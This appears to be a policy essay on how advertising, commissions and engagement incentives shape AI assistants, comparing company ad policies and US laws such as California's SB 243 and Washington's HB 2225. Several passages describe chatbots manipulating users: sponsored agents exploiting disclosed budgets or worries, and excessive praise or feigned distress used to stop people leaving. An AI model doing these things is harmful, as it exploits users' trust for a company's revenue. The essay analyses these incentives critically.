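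*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the official advertising policies of several companies as of May 2026. Google could place ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft kept ads separate from its assistant's response. Anthropic allowed no ads in conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell them something. Anthropic argues that even clearly separate ads would encourage a company to get people to use its assistant for longer and return more often. It adds that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue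 targets depend on it.

The first of these arguments is weaker when advertisers pay per click than when they pay per display. The second has some support from ChatGPT, whose ad formats expanded within eight months from a labeled box under an answer to pictures shown during image generation. Throughout that time, OpenAI has kept its rule that ads don't influence answers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it earns money from business contracts and subscriptions and competes with a free, ad-supported ChatGPT. Anthropic says it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the decision.

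Without ads, Anthropic still has an incentive to keep people coming back, because it wants subscribers to renew. But an extra message from a subscriber on a flat fee brings in no revenue and costs money to answer.

Meta's incentives are closest to those of a feed company because it runs Facebook and Instagram. Ji and colleagues note that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalize advertising across its apps. Meta announced the policy in October 2025 and said it would apply to posts as well as ads. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. A conversation with Meta AI can therefore make money for Meta without containing an ad, because what the person reveals makes the ads on Facebook and Instagram more valuable.

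### Assistants that sell and buy

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. ChatGPT's own answers stay independent, but the sponsored agent works for a business, and users may tell it about their budget or worries as readily as they would tell ChatGPT. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, most models used such disclosures when instructed to promote a company's preferred option.

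Personal agents can also buy things. OpenAI's Dots, for instance, can make purchases through accounts that the user connects. If a company takes a commission, its profit from a task is

profit = commission rate × price paid − cost of the task

An assistant company that earns commissions gains when users buy more expensive things or things they don't need. A 2% commission, for example, brings in $8 on a $400 flight and $16 on an $800 one. The company gains nothing from keeping the user's attention, and a faster agent costs less to run. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on completed sales and that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed.

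Anthropic supports agents that handle a purchase from beginning to end, provided that the user, not an advertiser, initiates it. This rule would exclude unrequested product suggestions, but a company that took commissions could still favor an expensive option after a user asked for help.

### Stated aims and known practice

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success, introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT should help people think through a decision such as whether to leave a partner, without giving them an answer. The reminder offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". It may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change what the model has learned to write.

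In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses engagement more directly. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because the friend does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

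Both documents concern a model's behavior. A company could train two versions that follow such a document equally well, then release the one that brings people back more often. OpenAI's known practices offer mixed evidence. It has cut back on teasers and needless follow-up questions, which a company trying to maximize messages would have kept, but it has also set a target for daily users. These would be compatible if people returned only because ChatGPT helped them, but no one can tell from a count of daily users why they came back.

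### Staff and tools from social media

Some of the people who now build assistants learned their methods at feed companies. Fidji Simo, who signed OpenAI's January announcement on advertising, previously ran the Facebook app. Vijaye Raji spent about a decade at Facebook before founding Statsig, which sold other companies the kind of experiment software Facebook used internally. OpenAI bought Statsig for a reported $1.1 billion.

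These moves make it easier to run a feed company's experiments on an assistant, but they don't determine what the experiments measure. Statsig's software can compare two versions by daily visits or by survey answers collected a month later. An executive's background in social media also doesn't predict a company's choices very well. Anthropic hired Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, as chief product officer in 2024, and less than two years later it ruled out ads in Claude.

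### Laws on engagement design

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Companies must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and people harmed by a violation of the law can sue.

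An earlier draft of the law would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law lets companies rank responses by whether users will continue the conversation. A reminder every three hours would come too late for most conversations and wouldn't address emotional appeals to users who try to leave.

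Washington State went further with a 2026 law, HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. For minors, it requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a chatbot. Its examples include excessive praise meant to prolong use, and pretending to be lonely or distressed when the user wants to leave. These match several of the appeals that De Freitas and colleagues tested. The appeal that kept people longest, a promise of one more thing to say, relies on curiosity and may fall outside the law. The rule doesn't protect adults, and it may be hard to apply to behavior that a model learned in training without anyone intending it.

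Ji and colleagues report that in 2026 US Senator Edward Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI already kept ads from users it believed were under 18 during its test of ads in ChatGPT, so for ChatGPT the bill would mainly require what the company had chosen to do. The bill would not affect subscriptions, which also give a company reason to keep young users coming back.

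The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has so far asked companies about engagement but has not set rules for it. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from user engagement. In 2026 it also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, but the documents it reportedly sought concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a chatbot that lies to keep someone from leaving might count as deceptive. It is much less clear how the same law would treat a ranker that favors whichever honest reply keeps people talking.
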